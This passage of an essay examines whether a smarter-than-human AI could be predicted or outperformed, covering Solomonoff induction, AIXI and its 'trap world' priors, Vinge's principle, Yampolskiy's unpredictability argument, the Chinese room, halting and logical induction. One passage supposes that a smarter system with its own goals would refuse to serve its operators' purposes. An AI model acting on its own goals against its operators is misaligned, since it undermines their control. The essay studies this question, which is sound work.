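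Another of Legg's results mostly answers this objection. He showed that sequences that only a complex predictor can learn take an extremely long time to produce. If some program prints the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n, then a single short predictor will learn the sequence. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. A rival that spends 10¹¹ steps on each bit is within the 2ⁿ limit from the 42nd bit on. Every AI system that anyone could build also falls within this limit, so a simple universal system with unlimited time could eventually learn to predict any of them.

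The short predictor is far too slow to use in practice. After 100 bits, it takes about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess, and it can't find a rival's program until it has seen at least as many bits as the program contains. Legg's first theorem also has a version in which complexity includes running time, since flipping a bit takes almost no time. So when both sides have limited time, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself, counting length and running time together.

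Legg also concluded that beyond a certain n, no consistent formal system can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of up to n bits. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. That predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the theorem that it must be about n bits long. Legg estimated that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable formal systems. He concluded that people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment, which is how they have developed language models.

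### Coming close to the ideal

Developers train language models to minimise log loss, the same quantity that Solomonoff's predictor keeps low. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training a large model on internet text can be seen as a limited approximation to universal prediction, one that improves with scale. The report says the arguments for this are neither complete nor conclusive.

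*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows how much of Solomonoff's guarantee an approximation keeps. If a predictor's total log loss, averaged over all sources by their weights, is η bits higher than the ideal, its extra prediction error is also about η on average. But for a particular source with a description length of K bits, the extra error can be about η × 2ᴷ.

Suppose a sequence begins with bits that have a very small average probability, q. Suppose also that a predictor matches the ideal one, except that after this opening it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next N bits. This raises the average loss by at most qN bits. If q is 2⁻³⁰ and the allowed increase is 0.001 bits, N can be about a million. A predictor that is nearly perfect on average could therefore do no better than chance for a million bits in a row, on a sequence that a program of roughly 30 bits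 might produce.

Li and Teng think this helps explain why models with high benchmark scores can fail in rare situations. Their proof shows only that such bad approximations exist, not that training produces them. They also show that the extra error is limited if the new tasks aren't much rarer in training than in use. If no source is more than C times as common in use as in training, the average extra error is at most log C + C × η, up to a constant factor. Developers can therefore protect against large errors on a rare kind of task by adding more training examples of it, which lowers C.

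Sterkenburg is sceptical that the comparison with Solomonoff's predictor explains much, because any computable method counts as an approximation of the predictor under some choice of universal machine and time limit. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that supporters also rely on two replies that conflict. They answer the objection that the predictor isn't computable by saying that people can use an approximation, and the objection that its predictions depend on the choice of universal machine by saying that different versions will converge as data comes in. But two computable approximations needn't converge. Sterkenburg's objection seems right, but it leaves open whether training on broad data gives models assumptions that suit the actual world.

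### AIXI

Unlike a predictor's guesses, an agent's actions affect what it sees next. In 2000 Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with planning to define AIXI, an agent meant to act in any computable environment. At each step, an agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. For every possible plan, including what to do after each possible observation, it calculates the expected future reward in each of these environments and takes the weighted average. It then takes the first action of the best plan and repeats the calculation after the next observation.

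Unlike agents that get a bonus for trying anything new, AIXI explores an unfamiliar option only if the information it gains is likely to bring enough reward later.

Genewein and colleagues note that no agent gets a higher reward than AIXI on the weighted average over all computable environments, but AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in each one. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors and can never go back. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to nothing. In another, the rewards are swapped. Whichever door AIXI chooses, a trivial program that always picks the other door will outperform it in one of these worlds. So a much less intelligent system can outperform AIXI in a world that the system happens to suit.

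AIXI is not computable either. Programs can approximate it, and they improve with more computing power, but the simplest versions need vastly more power for each small gain. AIXI also considers only computable environments, so its hypotheses don't include any environment that contains AIXI itself or another uncomputable agent like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory for several universal agents that interact. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to pursue goals other than an external reward.

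### A bad choice of universal machine

The choice of universal machine matters little for Solomonoff's predictor, because switching to another machine changes description lengths by no more than the length of a translator. With a 50-bit translator, the bound on errors rises by at most about 50. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI has no similar guarantee, though many people had expected one.

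They start with any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing". Then they describe a trap world, which looks exactly like an ordinary world as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives zero reward forever after the agent breaks it once. Finally, they choose a universal machine on which the trap world has a very short program, so the trap world gets a large weight.

While AIXI follows the rule, its observations are the same in the trap world as in an ordinary one, so it never gets evidence against the trap. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the trap world keeps a weight of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number they can choose. If ε is 0.01, the weight is about 99%, and the expected reward for breaking the rule is at most 0.0099, even if doing so leads to the best possible outcome in all ordinary worlds. AIXI therefore follows the rule as long as its expected reward for following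 it is above 0.01.

For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the rule gets only every third bit right. AIXI follows the rule and earns an average of 1/3 per bit, while an agent that guesses at random earns 1/2.

The bad machine is fairly similar to a good one. When ε is 0.01, it can run the good machine's programs with a translator of about seven bits. Solomonoff's predictor would make at most about seven extra errors using the bad machine, because it sees the correct bit whether or not it guessed right. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it can keep a false belief about other actions indefinitely.

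This is a problem for premise 4, the claim that any gap between a universal system and a smarter one is a gap in speed and memory. AIXI has unlimited speed and memory by definition and can run every program, yet a coin can outperform it forever when it lacks a reasonable starting point. Deutsch could reply that people can criticise their starting assumptions and decide to test them. That may be true, but then their advantage comes from their willingness to test assumptions, which universality doesn't guarantee.

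Leike and Hutter also show that if only rewards within a fixed number of steps count, there is a machine on which AIXI values all actions equally, so its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another machine on which AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, never acts.

There is no agreed test for ruling out these machines as contrived and choosing a natural one instead. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest calling a machine natural if it needs only a short translator to run on an agreed reference machine. But they admit that looking for the most natural machine is circular, and nobody has agreed on a reference machine. The test may also be too weak, because the translators in both directions are fairly short for a rule as simple as "do nothing". In practice, people would probably avoid such extreme choices, but they couldn't rely on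 AIXI to correct a milder bias of the same kind.

### Which kinds of optimality survive

The choice of machine also affects Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score, the average that AIXI maximises. On a suitable machine, a system that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score, and AIXI can get close to the lowest if it uses a different machine from the examiner. So without an agreed machine, the score can't show which of two systems is smarter.

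A definition that avoids weights is that A outperforms B only if A does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent outperforms another in this sense. If A and B ever act differently, some environment rewards B forever after that point and gives A nothing. Every agent is therefore optimal by this standard, which makes the standard useless. The result also means that no system could be smarter than people in every computable environment, though one could easily be smarter in all the environments people care about.

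The other standards that researchers have proposed are either impossible to meet or harder to meet than they first seemed.

| Standard | Which agents meet it |
|---|---|
| The highest reward in the actual world | Only agents that know the world in advance can guarantee it |
| No other agent does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | All agents |
| The highest weighted average over all computable worlds | AIXI, but only for its own universal machine |
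| Eventually acting as well as possible in every computable world | No deterministic agent, and so not AIXI |
| Coming as close as one likes to the best possible value, on average over time | BayesExp, an agent with extra exploration, but not AIXI |

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act as well as possible in every computable world. AIXI does not, because it may stop exploring too early. More exploration helps. For example, the agent can occasionally pick one of the possible worlds at random, according to their weights, and act for a while as if it were the real one.

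Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, proved a stronger guarantee for a new agent called AIQI. AIQI predicts how much reward each action will lead to, without simulating the world. It takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. In every environment of a given class, AIQI eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible value. By contrast, no deterministic agent can guarantee a margin smaller than a quarter of the maximum reward in all computable environments.

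The proof requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the truth about its own future rewards, which depend on how AIQI behaves. A known method achieves this in theory, but it isn't computable. Kim and Lee have run experiments with a computable approximation.

These guarantees have a drawback in worlds where some mistakes are permanent. They compare the agent with the best that anyone could do from its present situation, so an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal if nobody could do better inside the trap. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to explore even when it predicts that doing so is very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. AIQI's random actions carry a similar risk. If future rewards lose 10% of their value with each step and the margin is 0.1, Kim and Lee's proof allows one random action in 1,000 steps. With ten possible actions, one of which destroys the agent,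 AIQI would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of randomly choosing the fatal action at each step. Once it did, an agent that had known from the start to avoid that action would outperform it, and no amount of extra speed or memory would let AIQI catch up.

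## Predicting a smarter agent and having its abilities

Solomonoff's predictor would eventually be able to predict all of the chess program's moves just from watching it play. It could then play as well as the program by making whatever move it expected the program to make. If perfect prediction always brings equal ability, people may never be able to predict a system smarter than themselves.

### Vinge's principle

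The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write a story about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on the AI safety reference site Arbital, quotes editor John Campbell's rejection: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can call a character a genius, but has to think of the character's brilliant ideas first. Authors can get around this by spending a week on a reply that the character gives in a second.

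Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If one of its programmers had known where it would move in every position, that programmer could have beaten Kasparov too. So when the programmers built a program that played better than they did, they could no longer predict its exact moves, at least without a machine's help.

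Predicting some of the moves is much easier, but a player can be good at predicting grandmasters' moves and still lose to nearly all of them. Suppose a club player can name nine out of ten of Deep Blue's moves. In a 40-move game, the player has about a 1.5% chance of predicting every move, and on average will have to find four moves alone, any of which could lose the queen.

The principle doesn't hold in very simple domains. Most people can learn to play noughts and crosses well enough that no opponent, however intelligent, can beat them. They still can't predict whether the opponent will start in the centre or in a corner, because both openings lead to a draw. So a person can match a system's ability without being able to predict its moves.

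Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes another kind of task in which extra intelligence brings little benefit. Such a task has one excellent solution, but near misses give no clue to it, as with the lock with a 100-bit combination. Vinge's principle applies to tasks between these extremes, where more thinking keeps producing better results. A task can also allow more strategies than its rules suggest. For example, a clever noughts and crosses player might beat a human by distracting or bribing them.

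Whether Vinge's principle applies to chess depends on how much time the players have, since a player with unlimited time could play perfectly too.

### Surer of the result than of the moves

Someone playing Deep Blue can't predict its 20th move but can be almost certain of losing. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. The more capable we think a program is, the less sure we are of its next action and the more sure we are of the final result.

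This seems odd, because the result of a game depends only on the moves. Arbital explains it with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using your probabilities. You then make the same predictions about each program's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move probably has an advantage you missed, and your chances are worse than you thought, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

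The difference is that you also know Deep Blue chooses each move because its calculations rate that move highest, which your probabilities leave out. You can use this knowledge to predict who will win without doing the calculations yourself, but you would have to do them to predict the move.

A forecast of this kind usually depends on knowing the system's goal. But Arbital suggests that people who found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Knowing the domain also helps. Someone from the 11th century who looked at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner would probably not recognise it as a way to cool a room.

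### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned Vinge's principle into a proof by contradiction, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

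Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its goals. He accepts that people may be able to do better than chance and can often predict the overall outcome.

The proof depends on unstated assumptions about time and access to the code. Suppose the organisers of a chess match pause the program on every turn until the weak player has worked through the printout. The player then predicts every move and can make the same decisions. Whether this makes the player "as smart" depends on whether the test is timed. Steps 3 and 4 don't contradict each other if step 3 refers to an untimed test and step 4 to a timed one.

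Step 3 also assumes that the predictor works out the decisions alone. If the program emailed each move to the player in advance, the player could predict it perfectly and play just as well, but nobody would say the player had become smarter. Arbital avoids this problem by specifying that the programmers can't predict the moves "without machine aid".

A reader of the Arbital page argued in a comment that if Deep Blue counts as more intelligent than people, and not just faster, the principle needs a time limit.

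The proof works with the missing conditions added. A person who has no more time than the superintelligence, and who has neither its code nor any help, can't predict all its decisions in a domain where it is smarter. But this is close to being true by definition, and Deutsch could accept it, since he never denied that faster systems outperform slower ones when time is short.

Yampolskiy goes on to conclude that unpredictability will forever make it impossible for AI to be 100% safe, but this doesn't follow. A programmer who can't predict any of a chess program's moves can still guarantee that they will all be legal, by having the program choose from a list of legal moves. It may be much harder to give useful guarantees about a system that can do almost anything, but not simply because people can't foresee its exact actions.

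He also suggests, as a simple heuristic, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. RandomBlue is a counterexample, because its next move is exactly as hard to predict as Deep Blue's. A program that is worse than people overall may still be unpredictable if it searches among options that people find hard to handle, a point Yampolskiy quotes from another Arbital page.

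### Who is playing?

If there is no clock, the player with the printout can copy all the program's moves and tie with it. A beginner can do something similar without any code by playing two grandmasters by post, White against one and Black against the other, and sending each grandmaster's moves to the other. The beginner is certain to score one point out of two, though in a sense the grandmasters are just playing each other.

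Copying works this well because both sides in chess have nearly the same position and the same aim. It is less reliable elsewhere. If a trading program sells a company's shares, other people can copy it only if they own some, and they may get a worse price because the program sold first. In a contest, though, a player who can run the opponent's program ahead of time may be able to do better than copy it.

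The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies Turing's chess program as the origin of the question of who is playing. The person who carried out the program's instructions didn't need to know the rules of chess, or even that the instructions were for a game. A string such as "N–QB7" could be meaningless to them. People outside the room who saw only the moves might think someone inside played chess well.

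In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle used a similar story to argue that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to send back correct answers in Chinese. They think he speaks Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program does nothing more than he does, so Searle concluded that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

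The most common answer, known as the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of person, instructions, symbols and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise everything, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger meant.

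The philosopher David Cole replied that even then there might be two minds in one head. If someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't be about Searle or draw on his memories or opinions. If anyone understands the questions, it is a different person created by the program. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that following a procedure could produce an understanding that doesn't affect the consciousness of the people following it.

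The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich had described a similar case in his 1961 story *The Game*. In it, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking, and he may be right, but the students' calculations did produce a translation.

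Philosophers still disagree about whether anything in the Chinese room understands Chinese. Most of them, including those who defend the systems reply, accept that the person in the room doesn't. This is a serious problem for the part of premise 5 which says that whoever can run a system can understand whatever it understands. It also shows that Deutsch's claim that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can" is ambiguous. If Cole is right, the brain of someone who had memorised an AGI's program could contain all the AGI's thoughts, even though that person had none of them.

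### Einstein's brain in a book

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter replaced the Chinese speaker with Einstein in *A Conversation with Einstein's Brain*, a dialogue in *The Mind's I*, the 1981 anthology he edited with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The dialogue describes an imaginary book that records Einstein's brain, with a page of numbers for each neuron. The reader turns a question into nerve signals, follows the signals from page to page, and turns the result back into the words Einstein would have said.

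A reader who knew no physics could eventually use the book to produce an excellent answer to a difficult problem. Visiting each of its roughly 86 billion pages once, at one page a second, would take about 2,700 years. The reader and the book together have Einstein's ability in physics, except for his speed. Without the book, the reader knows no more physics than before, apart from anything learned from the answers.

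This difference between the reader's ability and that of the whole arrangement has no effect on a score that counts only the answers, as long as the reader has the book and enough time and makes no mistakes. It matters in other circumstances:

- **The operator loses access to the program.** A chess player who has to leave the printout outside the tournament hall goes back to playing at club level.
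- **The operator makes a slip.** Someone who knows chess may notice that the move on the paper gives away the queen, and check the calculation. Someone who sees only meaningless strings will send the move.
- **The task changes.** If the organisers announce that stalemate now counts as a win, a player who understands the program's moves can start to adapt them. An operator who doesn't understand them has only the instructions for the old game.
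- **The operator wants something that the program doesn't.** Einstein's book will refuse a request if Einstein would have refused it. The reader can close the book, but has no obvious way to make it help.

The last case matters most for a smarter system with goals of its own. Running such a system doesn't give people its abilities for their own purposes, the way learning to do the work themselves would.

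One could object that people also depend on processes in their own brains that they don't understand. Copeland points out that parts of the brain solve the equations for catching a cricket ball, though hardly any fielder could write them down. We still say that the fielder caught the ball. By the same reasoning, a player who had memorised the chess program and could run it mentally at tournament speed would be a very strong player, even if they couldn't explain a single move.

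Some philosophers extend this to tools. Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man who has lost much of his memory and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. They think the notebook can do the job of his memory. Deutsch could similarly count the printout as part of the player. But then the program is playing against a copy of itself with a slow human assistant, and a tie is no evidence that the human could have played well without it. If people count every system they can run as part of themselves, nothing they can run will outperform them, however little they contribute.

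### Predicting without emulating

Emulating a program often takes more computation than is needed to predict its output. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to a million, one at a time. Emulating it takes a million additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, almost at once. In a chess position with one clearly best move, a grandmaster may need a few seconds to name the move that a program takes 10¹¹ steps to find. Ability can even make a system easier to predict. For example, a strong player who can give checkmate in one move will do so, while a beginner may not notice it.

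Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that many processes have no such shortcut. One of his best-known examples, Rule 30, starts with a row of cells that contains a single 1 and is otherwise all 0s. In the next row, a cell becomes 1 in either of two cases:

- its left neighbour was 1, and both the cell itself and its right neighbour were 0;
- its left neighbour was 0, and the cell itself, its right neighbour or both were 1.

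The first five rows, without the 0s at either end, are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. Their middle digits are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and these digits look random as the pattern continues. Wolfram found no way to get the millionth middle digit without computing the rows before it, which takes up to about a trillion single-cell updates.

He based the idea mainly on computer experiments of this kind, which can't rule out a shortcut that nobody has noticed. The time hierarchy theorem does prove something similar, that no program can solve certain problems much faster than the known method.

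Yampolskiy takes irreducibility to mean that one can't predict a program's complex behaviour without running the program. This is too strong if it covers every kind of prediction. He himself cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found simplified versions of some irreducible systems that reproduce the originals' large-scale behaviour and ignore the details. A forecast that Deep Blue will win similarly gets the result right and leaves out the moves.

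Irreducibility also applies to every system equally. A smarter system would still have to work through Rule 30 row by row, and its only advantage would be speed.

### The halting problem

Some questions about programs have no general method of solution at all, fast or slow. The most famous is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Turing's 1936 result is easiest to prove with another diagonal argument:

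1. Suppose a program H can take any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether that program would stop on that input.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of a program p and asks H whether p would stop if it received its own text as input. If H answers yes, D runs forever. If H answers no, D stops.
3. Give D its own text. If H answers that D will stop, D runs forever. If H answers that D will run forever, D stops.

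H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

Many other forecasts are impossible for the same reason. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and then resigns a game of chess. The new program resigns if and only if M stops, so a method that could tell, for every program, whether it will ever resign would also solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this impossibility to any question about what a program computes, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

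Someone who has an AI's code, a record of its inputs and unlimited time can find out what it does on any particular day by emulating it, but there is no general way to find out that it will never do a certain thing. A program that has run for a million years without stopping may still stop in the next second. So alanf's claim that people can learn what an AI would do by simulating it is true only for limited periods.

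Smarter systems have no advantage on the halting problem, because no program can solve it. But this result rules out only methods that work for every program. For example, a chess program with fixed limits on the number of moves and the time for each move will clearly stop. Yampolskiy quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who wrote that there are fundamental limits to verifying that code will always behave well unless we run it and watch. But programmers can sometimes prove that a particular program always behaves in a certain way without running it, and watching it for a while could never prove that.

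### Learning results before the computation ends

A forecaster that can't be certain may still give good probabilities. Ordinary probability theory isn't much help here, because it treats anything that follows from known facts as already known. Under that assumption, someone who knows how to calculate π but has never worked out its 87,653rd digit should already be certain whether that digit is even.

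Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, developed a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to such facts. They imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. A slow process of deduction proves more statements as the days pass. The traders are programs whose daily running time may grow only polynomially with the number of days. The prices count as reasonable if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

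To find prices like this, the method does the following each day:

1. It adds another trader from a list of all possible ones, and combines the traders so far into a single large trader, with a budget for each to stop it from losing too much.
2. It looks for prices at which the combined trader would gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. On day n the limit is 2⁻ⁿ dollars. Such prices always exist, because the traders have to change their orders smoothly as prices change.
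3. It uses these prices as its probabilities for that day.

The daily limits add up to one dollar, so the combined trader can never gain more than that. No single trader can make unlimited profits, because if one could, the combined trader could too.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run as its input n grows, and there is no general proof that these are its only outputs. The program might not finish running on input n until long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, from some day on, the market will still give a probability close to 1 by day n that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2. If the prices of these statements kept falling clearly below one dollar, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the program to finish and collect the dollar. Repeating this forever would earn the trader unlimited profits, which the method doesn't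 allow. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares the source of such statements to the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was often right about results he hadn't proved.

When the traders can't find a pattern, the market learns the frequencies instead. If nobody can predict distant digits of π efficiently, the market will give a probability of about 10% to each claim that a particular distant digit is a 7.

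The method would produce something very like Vingean uncertainty if it were applied to a long series of games between two deterministic chess programs. If the stronger program always won, the market would come to assign a high probability to its victory in game n before anyone could finish computing the game. If the traders could find no pattern in that program's 20th moves, the market's probability that it would move a knight on move 20 would only reflect how often it did so across the games.

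The method can also learn about halting. If a list of programs is easy to generate and they all stop, the market eventually gives each new program on the list a high probability of stopping, even if it will run for an enormous time first. If none ever stop, then for any time limit that a program can calculate, the market eventually gives each new program a low probability of stopping within it. This doesn't contradict Turing's proof, because the market gives only probabilities and may be wrong for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, how long the market will take to give it a probability near 1.

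Garrabrant and colleagues describe the method as theoretically interesting but "ultimately impractical", since it uses computing power very inefficiently and may take an extremely long time to learn a pattern. Still, it shows that emulation isn't the only general way to predict programs, and that a slow system can predict a lot about a computation it has no time to run.

One result is that a predictor can learn to trust a smarter version of itself that has had more time to think. Roughly, the market eventually learns to give a statement a probability of at least 95%, on the condition that the statement's future price will be above 95 cents. It can do this without knowing how the future price will be reached. The exceptions are statements about the market's own prices, such as a statement that is true only if its own price on a certain day is below 50 cents. If the market were sure that this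 statement was true, the price would be high, which would make the statement false. For a series of such statements, the market learns to set the price so close to 50 cents that no trader can tell whether it will be above or below.

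## What planning needs beyond a simulation

People who can't run a smarter rival's program might simulate the world instead. If they could simulate every plan, they could pick the one that worked best, and they wouldn't need the rival's program. Chess is a good test of this idea because everyone who knows the rules has a perfect simulator of the game. The rules determine which position follows from any legal move and who has won at the end. A grandmaster still beats a beginner who learned the rules an hour ago, even though both have the same simulator.

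### From simulating to choosing

To choose a move with a simulator, a planner goes through four steps:

1. Propose some actions.
2. Run each one forward in the simulator, along with the possible replies.
3. Score the results.
4. Choose the action with the best score.

Suppose White is choosing between capturing a pawn with the queen and moving a rook, and counts a pawn as one point and a queen as nine. After the capture, Black can trap the queen, which leaves White eight points down, or miss the chance, which leaves White one point up. After the rook move, neither side can win anything. White assumes that Black will find the better reply, so White scores the capture −8 and the rook move 0, and moves the rook. The simulator supplied only the positions. White also had to think of looking at these two moves, assign values to the pieces and assume how Black would reply.

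The rules for moving chess pieces don't determine what White is trying to achieve. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) deals partly with selfmates, puzzles in which White has to force Black to checkmate White. A solver can use the same simulator as for a normal game, but many of the best moves in a selfmate would be terrible in a normal game.

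Tracing every continuation to its end would take no judgement, but the number of continuations grows very fast. If there are 30 options at every turn, there are 30¹⁰ (about 590 trillion) possible sequences of ten moves, five by each side. A computer that tries a million of these a second needs 19 years. Each further move multiplies the work by 30, so a computer 30 times as fast can search only one move further in the same time.

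A planner can skip many of these futures without choosing a worse move. Once it finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. This method is called alpha–beta pruning, and if the planner always looks at the best move first, it cuts the 590 trillion futures to about 49 million, which take 49 seconds. But to look at the best moves first, the planner must already have a good idea of which ones they are. Good proposals can therefore cut the search from 19 years to 49 seconds with the same simulator and the same computer. A planner that considers only the three most promising moves at each turn has 59,049 futures to run, though it will miss any good move that isn't among the three.

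### Games that no shortcut can solve

Perhaps a clever enough player could avoid the search altogether. A large number of possible moves doesn't rule this out. As the mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel points out, the game of nim can have more moves than chess and still have a very easy winning strategy. In nim, players take turns to remove any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The strategy is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101. Only the middle column has an odd number of 1s, so the right move is to take two counters from the heap of three, leaving 001. Any move the opponent then makes breaks the pattern, and the player can always restore it without looking ahead.

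In 1981 Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess has no such trick if the board can be any size. In their version, described in the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*, the board has n × n squares and each side has one king, but the numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens grow with the board. Deciding who can force checkmate from a given position then takes exponential time.

The proof uses chess pieces to build another game, in which each player has a set of switches and must flip exactly one per turn. A player loses if their move makes a certain logical formula about the switches true. Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra had already shown that any problem a computer can solve in exponential time can be turned into a position in such a game. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein represented each switch by a small group of pieces in which a rook has two safe squares, one for "on" and one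 for "off". They arranged the rest of the board so that White can force checkmate exactly when the first player can win the switch game. A fast method for chess would therefore give a fast method for every problem solvable in exponential time, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

Brute force solves the problem in exponential time. A program lists every possible position and marks those where Black is checkmated. It then works backwards, marking a position if White is to move and some move leads to a marked position, or if Black is to move and every move does. When it can't mark any more, the marked positions are exactly those from which White can force a win. Each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 13 to the power of n² arrangements, each with either side to move.

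The theorem sets no such limit for the ordinary board. As *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* notes, ordinary chess is a finite game, so in principle a player could look up the right move in an enormous table. The proof also depends on games being able to last exponentially many moves. If a rule like the usual fifty-move rule caps their length, a program can find the right move with a modest amount of memory, and nobody has proved that it needs exponential time.

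A simulator can be trivial to run even when planning with it is this hard. Levin's lecture notes, *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), describe a game called Linear Chess, played on a single row with one side's pieces all on the left and the other's all on the right. Only the two pieces at the border fight. A simple rule determines which wins, and the winner's side replaces the losing piece with one of its own, chosen from a table. A child could run this game with a strip of paper, but no program can solve it in less than exponential time.

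These limits apply to a smarter system as much as to people, but the theorem still allows such a system to plan much better than people do. A chess program can beat every grandmaster without playing perfectly, as long as it makes fewer serious mistakes than they do.

### Checking an answer and finding one

Planning is easier without an opponent, and nobody knows whether it still takes exponential time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy because it contains only 44,850 pairs. But with three billion users, the number of possible groups has more than 2,200 digits, and according to Fortnow, nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

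NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows like some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. No one knows whether P equals NP. If they are equal, whenever people can check an answer quickly, they can also find one fairly quickly.

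If P equalled NP, a fast, exact simulator would be almost enough for planning. With a clear test of success and a limit on the plan's length, people can check any plan by running it once, so finding a plan that works is an NP problem. Levin's universal search would then find such plans efficiently without any skill at planning, although its constant factor might be astronomical. In a game against an opponent, such as chess, White can't show that a first move wins by running one line of play, because White needs an answer to every reply, and to every reply after that. Chess on boards of any size would therefore take exponential time even if P equalled NP.

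Most researchers think P and NP are different. Fortnow agrees, but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence at 96%. He lowered it from 97% to 95% in October, then raised it by a point in November, when AI systems proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture.

The answer might also matter less in practice than it seems. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P and NP could differ while existing programs did well on the problems people care about.

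### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Aaronson became less confident in October 2026 because the Exponential Time Hypothesis turned out to be false. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a standard search problem. The task is to decide whether some choice of true or false values for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition names three variables and requires at least one of them to have a particular value, such as "a is true, or b is false, or d is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that the number of steps any algorithm needs also grows exponentially, to at least 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c greater than 0.

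An OpenAI model found an algorithm that does. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in its running time is about

n × log log n / √(log n),

up to a constant factor. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ for every fixed c. In Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the company reports that one of its own models independently found the core of such an algorithm, without human input, in 14 million tokens of output.

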